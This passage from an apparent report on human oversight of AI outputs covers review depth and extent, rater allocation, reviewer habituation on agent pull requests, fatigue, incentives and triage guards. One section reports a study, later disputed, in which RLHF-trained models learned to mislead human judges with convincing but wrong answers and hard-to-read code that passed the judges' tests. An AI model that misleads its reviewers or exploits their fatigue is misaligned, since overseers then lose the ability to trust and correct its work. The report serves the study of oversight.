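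Another way is to have experts thoroughly re-review some of the outputs without seeing the first verdicts. Depth is then estimated as the share of the faults they find that the first reviewers also found. This uses real faults, but it takes many hours when faults are rare. The 155 outputs in the example contain about three faults in total, so at an hour per output, experts would need 155 hours to check how the first reviewers did on those three. If the experts missed faults themselves, they would overstate depth, because the first reviewers probably missed those faults too.

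A team can also give the same outputs to two reviewers who work independently. Say one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a depth of 0.5. The first found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests 0.6. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so about four of the estimated 20 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. With counts this small, the estimate is rough. The estimated total would have been 24 if both reviewers had found five of the same faults, and 17 if they had found seven.

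The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first reviewer found it. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 10 easy faults, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 30 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each reviewer then finds 12 faults on average, with 8.4 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 17 instead of the true 40. The estimated depth is 0.7 when the true depth is 0.3, so a bound that used this estimate would be far too tight. The error goes the other way if the reviewers specialise, for example if one looks for security holes and the other checks arithmetic, because they find few of the same faults.

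A third reviewer can test the assumption that reviewers miss faults independently and that all faults are equally hard to find. If it holds, the third reviewer should be as likely to find a fault that both of the others found as one that only one of them found. In the example with easy and hard faults, the third reviewer would find 87% of the faults that both found and 30% of those that only one found. A gap that large would show that the estimate of 17 is too low. But if no reviewer can see a certain kind of fault, none of these counts will include it. Seeded faults can reveal such a blind spot, provided someone thinks to plant that kind of fault.

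### More items or more raters

When it is clear what counts as a fault, a team with unread outputs will usually find more faults by reading a new output than by having a second person review the same one. At a depth of 0.44, a first review finds 44% of the faults in an output, and an independent second review finds another 25%. In the same time, the second reader could find 44% of the faults in an unread output. A second reader is more useful when people disagree about what counts as a fault. If six people out of ten would call a chatbot's reply offensive, a team that collects only one rating won't see that people disagree.

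Tests of AI models often rely on ratings like these, and their designers have to choose between more items and more raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, call this a choice between breadth and depth, where depth means the number of opinions on an item, not the chance of finding a fault. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, which Korn and Welty consider often too few.

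This advice comes from simulations that Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) report in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings and used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a set amount. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the models apart at a significance level of 5%. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

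The best split depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures how often a model's answer matches the most common human rating. Total variation measures how much the distribution of a model's answers differs from the distribution of human ratings. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget under each metric, for one size of difference between the models.

| Ratings | Budget (accuracy) | Raters per item (accuracy) | Budget (total variation) | Raters per item (total variation) |
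|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases when the metric was accuracy, but the best number was between 40 and 240 when the metric was total variation. Pandita and colleagues conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer are enough on every dataset for at least one metric.

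One reason for caution about the larger numbers of raters per item is that they leave very few items. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 raters per item covers only six conversations, and 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers a single tweet. Few people would trust a comparison of two models on one tweet, even if the difference were statistically significant. The recommendation also changes if the aim is a precise score instead of a significant difference. At the same budgets, one to eight raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation. Pandita and colleagues have not checked their results on newly collected ratings, which they say would cost more than their lab can afford.

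At least one comparison of real ratings supports rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies in which one person rated each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than studies in which two people rated each of n/2. The comparison did not include more than two raters per document, so it does not rule out an advantage for a hundred.

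However, the best number of raters per item is even higher in simulations that follow individual raters. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so one person's ratings of different items are not independent. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data, and the total number of ratings needed also rose.

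### Combining machine ratings with a few human ones

A cheap AI judge can rate every output, but its ratings may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses a small number of human ratings to correct the bias. Let f be the machine's rating of an output and Y the human rating, with 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. The estimated fault rate is

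average of f over outputs that only the machine rated + average of (Y − f) over outputs that both rated.

The second term estimates how far off the machine is on average. Both sets of outputs have to be random samples from the same source.

For example, say the machine rates 10,000 outputs and flags 5% as faulty. People and the machine then both rate another 200. People find 16 faulty outputs (8%) and the machine flags 12 (6%). The machine's rate is 2 percentage points too low on these 200, so adding 2 points to the original 5% gives a combined estimate of 7%. If people and the machine flagged 10 of the same outputs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for the 200 human ratings alone. Without the machine, people would have to rate about 360 outputs to reach the same precision.

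Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how good the machine is. *PPI++* (2023) points out that a poor machine can still make the intervals wider than those from human ratings alone. If the machine in the example flagged 5% of outputs at random, the standard error would rise to about 2.5 points. The remedy is to multiply every f in the formula by a weight λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average of the human ratings. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, and a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than that of human ratings alone.

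The method corrects the machine's errors but not the reviewers'. If the reviewers find only 44% of faults, the estimate settles on 44% of the true fault rate, and more machine ratings only make the wrong figure look more precise. It therefore makes sense to use the human hours for a few deep reviews, since the machine already covers the rest. Those reviews have to include outputs that the machine rated as sound. The correction also needs more reviews when faults are rare. If people carefully check 200 outputs and find no fault that the machine missed, the rule of three shows only that such faults make up at most 1.5% of outputs.

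### Feedback for training

Human ratings are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters make random mistakes, more ratings help because the mistakes largely cancel out. But if raters share a weakness, such as trusting answers that sound confident, the reward model learns that weakness too, and more ratings do not correct it.

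In an early experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of the time, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge 250 outputs per task from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The time limits applied only to this evaluation. For questions, the training signal came from a reward model based either on human judgments made without a time limit or on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the signal was whether the code passed the two simplest tests of each problem.

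After model training, the share of outputs that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The judges also became worse at spotting wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Judges' overall error rate, before | Judges' overall error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
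| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong outputs that judges rejected is roughly their depth, although a judge can also reject a wrong output by guessing. For programs, this share fell from about 70% before training to 52% after it, even though judges spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and ran slightly more tests. In terms of the earlier models, training lowered the detection curve, so judges reached less depth in the same time.

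Wen and colleagues found that the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

The evidence that ordinary training has this effect is now much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument for one of them, but none of the story. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to reward it for doing so, which left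 little for it to learn except how to argue persuasively.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. Neither setup reproduced the original finding that the reward rose while accuracy fell. They repeated only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they did not repeat the human judgments. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the training. The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

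The judges in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, but the new analysis casts doubt on whether a normal training setup would produce such answers. It also gives an extreme example of shallow feedback. A reward model that never sees the story cannot be used to check whether an answer about it is right, and rating more answers in the same way would not have helped. If the aim is to train a model to be correct, each rating has to be deep enough to distinguish correct answers from convincing ones before it is worth collecting more.

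### Examining a few contributions closely

Expecting a review can also change how people work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly test whether their staff understand the work that AI systems do for them. Each audit examines the people responsible for a contribution rather than the code. A contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, may involve hundreds of agent runs.

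Auditors from outside the company, with long-term access to its systems, choose contributions partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as a lack of human review. They study the code, results and records without telling the contributors, then give them short notice of an oral examination that might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors have to explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made certain decisions and what they found. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, though nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows.

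The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release, including for internal use, of anything that depends on the contribution until the contributors show that they understand it. Repeated failures can lead to suspension of the unit's right to release anything and withdrawal of earlier releases. Contributors can appeal, and individuals should not face disciplinary action.

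If a quarter of contributions should fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% should fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. This is the rule of three calculation with 99% confidence instead of 95%, and it assumes that audits catch every contribution that should fail. If they caught only 60% of them, the first case would take 29 audits instead of 17.

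Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to encourage staff to understand their work better, since anyone's contribution might come up. A simple model shows what this would require. Suppose keeping up with a contribution takes h hours of extra work, and failing an audit costs the contributors the equivalent of L hours. If they care only about time, they will do the extra work when

e × d × L > h,

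where e is the chance of an audit and d the chance that it exposes a lack of understanding. With 17 audits for 500 contributions, a depth of 0.8 and four hours of extra work, L has to be more than about 147 hours. A paused release could easily cost that much. A small extent can therefore be enough if the audits are deep and the consequences serious, although severe consequences would also give staff more reason to cram or to hide what they do not know.

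Nobody has tested whether audits have this effect. Bodkin and colleagues expect it, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. No company has used comprehension audits, and the grading rules are untried. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits over about three months, taking roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Auditors would first grade separately, with a target of 90% agreement, and participants would report in a survey whether the audits had changed how they work.

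High agreement between auditors would show that they apply the same standard, but they could still miss the same gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, the result would not show whether staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. Seeded failures might help. For example, some of the people being audited could claim to have contributed to work that only their colleagues did, and the pilot could record how often the auditors noticed. To measure how audits affect preparation, a company would also need to compare teams that expect audits with similar teams that do not.

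## What human reviewers do as the number of outputs grows

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer can choose depth freely, that depth rises with checking time, and that the last review of the day is as good as the first. Real reviewers may get tired, get used to approving, or stop expecting to find problems. Depth d then falls as extent e rises, and the catch rate becomes e × d(e).

Reviewing more outputs can still catch more faults, even if each output gets less attention. Suppose a reviewer reads twice as many outputs and depth drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The reviewer still catches a third more faults, and would catch fewer only if depth fell by more than half, to below 0.3. Most data on working reviewers show that review has become lighter, but they rarely show how much depth has changed.

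### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Much of the data comes from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. To change a project there, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on, send back or approve before someone merges it. Coding agents now submit pull requests too.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during about seven months of 2025. It compares the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the rate of requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

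The 14.5 points are the gap between the two ends of the trend. Approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

Approvals rose more consistently with a reviewer's experience than with the date. For each reviewer, Yu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted approval from both the date and the number of earlier reviews. The coefficient for earlier reviews was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for the date was positive for 46%, about what chance would produce. If approvals had risen only because agents wrote better code as 2025 went on, they would have risen with the date, however many reviews a person had done.

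They also checked whether the changes had become easier, but the median size stayed flat. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either. In the same repositories (each holds the code of one project), approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

These checks are not conclusive. A reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the regression has little data with which to separate the effects of experience and date. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and they note that all four main agents received updates during 2025. Better agents would explain why approval rose for agents' changes but not for people's. Developers may also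 have learned which tasks agents do well.

Yu and colleagues see the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, in which people react less to something the more often they encounter it. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most did cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to write when they approve a change than when they send it back, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers inspected changes just as closely. Under Lijo's model, a rational worker who believes that errors have become rarer should also check less.

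The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew longer. The wait doesn't measure how long people spent reading. Reviewers approved more and wrote less, but the data don't show that they missed more faults. Even if the depth of review had fallen by 22%, as comments did, a reviewer who read twice as many changes would catch 56% more faults.

### Review rates and comments across GitHub

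Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests merged over a longer period in 2,135 repositories for AI software. They looked for traces of AI use, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so the group without traces probably includes some AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter into a separate group, whether or not they used AI.

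| Author of the change | Share with human review, March 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 78% | 82% | 79% | 3.90 | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| Trace of AI | none found | 71% | 71% | none found | 2.19 | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 48% | 43% | 20% | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The comment figures cover only changes that a person other than the author reviewed.

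The share of merged changes with human review held up well for ordinary authors, even though the monthly number of merged changes from them rose about two and a half times. The number of repositories active enough to be counted also more than doubled, so there were probably more reviewers. For high-volume accounts, the share fell from 48% to 20%. In repositories that were active throughout the period, it fell only from 49% to 44%, although it dipped below 30% in between, so much of the overall drop comes from repositories that entered the data later. Across all three groups, people reviewed 77% of merged changes in March 2024 and 68% in June 2026.

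The fall in comments looks steeper per line than per change, because changes have become longer. Among changes without a trace of AI that a person reviewed, the average length rose from about 370 lines in March 2024 to 600 in June 2026. Comments per line on these changes fell by 53%, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with a trace of AI also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, and averaged 770 lines.

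Neither measure is clearly the right one. If longer changes contain proportionally more faults, a steady number of comments per change means reviewers find a smaller share of them. But the line counts include software-generated files that nobody needs to read closely. AI review tools may also have taken over small remarks that people used to make, in which case human comments would drop without people reviewing less closely.

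Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests as Yu and colleagues. Of 33,596 such pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people visibly took part in 16%. Human participation seems to depend more on the repository than on who wrote the change. In repositories for which Duma and colleagues also had human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones.

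The content of people's comments did differ. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, for instance to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. Duma and colleagues also counted short remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so comment counts can overstate how much checking took place. They can also understate it, because a person who read a change without commenting left no record.

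In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. This seems to contradict habituation, and they conclude that research disagrees about whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker. However, they measured how many changes got a review, whereas Yu and colleagues measured signs of how closely people looked at the changes they did review. Both trends can be real, because people can review more of the agents' changes while reviewing each one less closely.

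Even figures for how much gets reviewed depend on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the result, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### A company that set out to double its output

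*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company with a mandate to double output using AI. Developers doubled their number of pull requests after about nine months with the tool. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they do not seem to have doubled the number by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer were up by about 77%, and lines changed were up by about 125%. If review hours had stayed the same, reviewers would have had less than half as much time per line.

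A company can respond to such a load by having humans review fewer outputs, instead of reviewing each one less closely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on a mid-sized company with a mandate to double its output. The company's review load rose in step with its output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

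Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. They asked some of those who were already working before AI-written code became common how review had changed. Of these, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster had grown, according to 42%, while 13% said it had eased. Fifty-six percent found review more mentally draining than before, and 24% disagreed.

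The respondents reported no clear change in how often their colleagues merged code before they could review it. They seem to have noticed a drop in how closely people reviewed more than in how much they reviewed, as in the GitHub data. Only 9% of recipients answered the survey, and those who struggle with review may have been more likely to respond. Respondents' sense of their own thoroughness is also weak evidence of how many faults they missed.

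Some of the lost depth may reflect a change of focus. 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Reviewers who make this shift may find more design faults and fewer mistakes in individual lines, which an average figure for depth would hide.

### Fatigue, time pressure and rare faults

Fatigue builds up over hours of work and should fade with rest, whereas habituation builds up over many encounters, so a weekend off would probably do little to undo it. The trend that Yu and colleagues found runs over weeks and months, which fits habituation or learning better than fatigue. The answers about mental drain in Newman and colleagues' survey fit fatigue better, but nobody has measured how thoroughly reviewers check AI-written code at different points in a working day.

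The evidence on time pressure is better. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same US patent examiners through a series of promotions and found that they searched less and granted more patents when a promotion cut the hours allotted to each application. The promotion rules set those hours, so the comparison does not depend on examiners choosing to spend more time on some applications than on others. But promoted examiners also have more experience and a new position, which could affect how they judge applications.

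Reviewers may also miss a larger share of faults because faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rare. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they report something.

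Some of these misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared in a simple search task when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly. But experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same scans in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

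If this also holds for AI outputs, the depth of a review depends on the fault rate as well as on time. The earlier finding that the best split between many outputs and few does not change with the fault rate assumed a fixed detection curve. If reviewers look less carefully as faults become rarer, each minute of checking achieves less and the curve shifts down. A more accurate AI system would then produce fewer faults, but reviewers would find a smaller share of them.

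The effect also makes depth harder to measure with seeded faults. A team that tests its reviewers on a batch where half the outputs are faulty will probably overestimate how well they do on ordinary days. For the radiologists, such a test would give a depth of 0.88, when their depth in daily work was 0.70. The team can avoid this by mixing in seeded faults slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, but it then has to wait longer for a usable estimate.

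All of this evidence comes from searching images. Reading code or checking an argument involves more reasoning, and the effect there could be smaller or larger.

### Paying people to stay careful

Even a reviewer who never tires may see little point in checking outputs that are nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school studied what it costs a company to keep such a reviewer careful. According to a partly AI-written summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI makes fewer errors. A company may then rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

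A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company cannot see whether a reviewer has read an output, but it does learn later whether the output contained a fault that got through. It pays a bonus w for each output where no fault turns up. A careful review costs the reviewer h minutes of effort and finds a fault with probability d, and a share p of outputs is faulty. If the reviewer approves an output unread, a fault turns up later with probability p. If the reviewer reads it carefully, this probability falls to p × (1 − d). Careful reading therefore raises the chance of a bonus by p × d, and a reviewer who cares only about pay and effort will do it if

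w × p × d > h.

If a review takes five minutes and has a depth of 0.8, the bonus must be worth more than about an hour of the reviewer's time when 10% of outputs are faulty, and more than ten hours when 1% are. The company would pay this bonus on almost every output, so careful review would soon cost far more than it was worth.

The result depends on what the company can observe. If it can confirm each fault that a reviewer finds, it can pay for confirmed faults instead. The bonus has to be just as large, but the company pays it only when a reviewer finds a fault, so the expected payment is about five minutes' worth per output, whatever the fault rate. However, reviewers would have a reason to report trivial faults, and their income would vary a lot from month to month. Seeded faults would make their income steadier, because the company knows where those faults are and can make sure that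 reviewers meet enough of them.

The Wharton summary suggests that AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others are easier to oversee than systems equally reliable at everything. Reviewers can then concentrate on the weak tasks. In the example, p would be higher for the outputs they read, so a smaller bonus would be enough.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If people get worse at reviewing as they review more, then beyond some point more review could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for an agent whose actions pass through a guard, which is software that gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold θ run automatically, and the rest go to a person for approval, so lowering θ gives the person more actions to review.

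The person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, and r_min, the lowest that reliability can go, is 0.2. If C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The chance of catching one falls to 0.5 by the 50th review and to 0.2 by the 65th, where it stays.

A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run, or if the guard sends it to the reviewer and the reviewer misses it. With D dangerous actions in total, of which the guard lets M run, the share that gets through is

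(M + sum of (1 − r(ℓ)) over the dangerous actions sent to the reviewer) / D.

A high threshold makes M large, while a low threshold makes ℓ large and r(ℓ) small. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and an AI model scored the rest.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
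|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard sends a larger share of actions for review. Turan states that this is a modelling result that follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and that establishing it empirically would require a study with human reviewers.

A tiring reviewer is not enough to produce the inverted U in this model. Suppose the guard picked n actions at random, and a share p of them were dangerous. The reviewer would catch

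p × (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n))

dangerous actions on average. Since r never falls below 0.2, this sum keeps growing with n, and sending everything would be safest. Safety falls in Turan's simulation because the guard has some ability to recognise danger. As the threshold drops, a growing proportion of the actions it adds are harmless, and they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Random selection would produce an inverted U only under a stronger form of fatigue, for example if a long queue made people rush every review from the start.

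The figures depend on other assumptions too. In the model, a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable, which Turan considers optimistic. Reviewers also never recover with rest, and every action tires them equally. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous, whereas most of what a working agent does is harmless. One person labelled the actions, and people can disagree about what counts as risky. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

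### Cutting back on purpose

Lighter review can also be a sensible decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users. Most did not think every output deserved close checking. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well so far. One said that they would not use an output directly if the task was important. In the earlier calculations, it was also roughly best to check high-stakes outputs more closely.

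People can also stop approving each action and instead monitor the whole run more loosely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have replaced a gate with a switch. The fall in approvals would then overstate the loss of oversight. But an interruption only helps if the user notices the fault in time, and frequent interruptions do not show how many faults users miss.

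Cutting back works only if people can tell which outputs are safe to skim. Some interviewees doubted that they always could. One said that when very busy, they might not realise they had stopped paying attention. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people on Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had a defect that caused it to fail the automatic checks, and in the rest it had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants left 43 unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had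 missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so it would be a poor guide to where to check more closely.

Faults were common in this experiment, so people can miss most silent faults even without the low-prevalence effect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This fits the idea that longer reviews find more faults, but the 10.8 minutes also include time spent repairing the code.

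A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, though not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Overall, they did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% compared with 39%). The numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference between 12 of 24 and one of 11 remained after adjusting for difficulty.

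### Whether shallow review erodes skill

Besides missing faults, a lighter review may make later reviews worse. Agarwal and colleagues propose this in a theory of code review built from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. According to the theory, people learn to review by reading code closely, so their skill grows more slowly when they review shallowly. They also learn less about what can go wrong because they spend less time writing code themselves. And if nobody reads the changes carefully, the team gradually loses its understanding of its own software, which Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt.

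In terms of the earlier models, a loss of skill lowers the detection curve, and comprehension debt also raises the orientation cost. Each hour of review then finds fewer faults. If the team responds by hurrying even more, depth falls again, and skill and understanding can decline further. A team that splits its hours to catch the most faults this month might therefore catch fewer next year than a team that reads some outputs more closely than it would under the stopping rule.

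Some evidence suggests that skill affects how closely people review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. How often people used AI agents made no clear difference. In the Chromium OS comparison, familiarity with the file also helped.

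The evidence that AI use weakens skill mostly concerns people who use AI to write code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. Reading code and debugging are close to what a reviewer does, but the experiments measured how well people learned over a short period, not whether experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees did describe their coding skills as "getting rusty", and blamed having AI generate everything.

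Newman and colleagues' survey partly supports this. Of the respondents who could compare, 62% said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring (19% disagreed), and 50% said that it was less useful for learning new ways to code (28% disagreed). But they were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). If comprehension debt were building up quickly, we might expect more of them to notice, although people don't always realize what they no longer understand.

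No one has directly tested whether shallow review itself erodes the skill needed for deep review. Agarwal and colleagues present the links in their theory as hypotheses for others to test, and their sources are opinions, some of which may be AI-written. To test the effect, researchers would have to assign similar reviewers to quick or thorough reviews for several months, then give both groups the same outputs with deliberately planted faults and equal time to find them.

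## Software that chooses which outputs a person reviews

Reviewers who cannot read everything can use a triage tool instead of choosing outputs at random. The tool scores every output for how likely it is to be faulty, and people review the outputs with the highest scores. Turan's guard, which sent risky actions to a person, was one such tool. The score may come from fixed rules, a second AI model that reads the output, or the first system's stated confidence in its answer.

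### Scores, thresholds and recall

Once the tool has scored the outputs, the team sets a threshold. A person reviews every output that scores above it, and the rest take effect without review. A lower threshold sends more outputs to people, so the threshold determines the extent of review, e.

*Recall* is the share of all faulty outputs that the tool flags. If people review everything it flags, then

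catch rate = recall × d.

When people choose outputs at random, recall equals e, which gives the earlier formula e × d. The catch rate cannot exceed recall, however careful the reviewers are.

A recall curve shows a tool's recall at each extent. For random selection the curve is a straight line, since a random tenth of the outputs contains, on average, a tenth of the faults. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a perfect tool reaches a recall of 100% at an extent of 2%. The curves of real tools lie between these two. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. Scores for sound and faulty outputs both follow a bell curve, but faulty outputs score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average.

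| Outputs flagged | Faulty outputs flagged | Recall | Share of flagged outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 6.2 | 31% | 22% |
| 75 | 10.0 | 50% | 13% |
| 169 | 13.8 | 69% | 8% |
| 319 | 16.8 | 84% | 5% |
| 509 | 18.7 | 93% | 4% |

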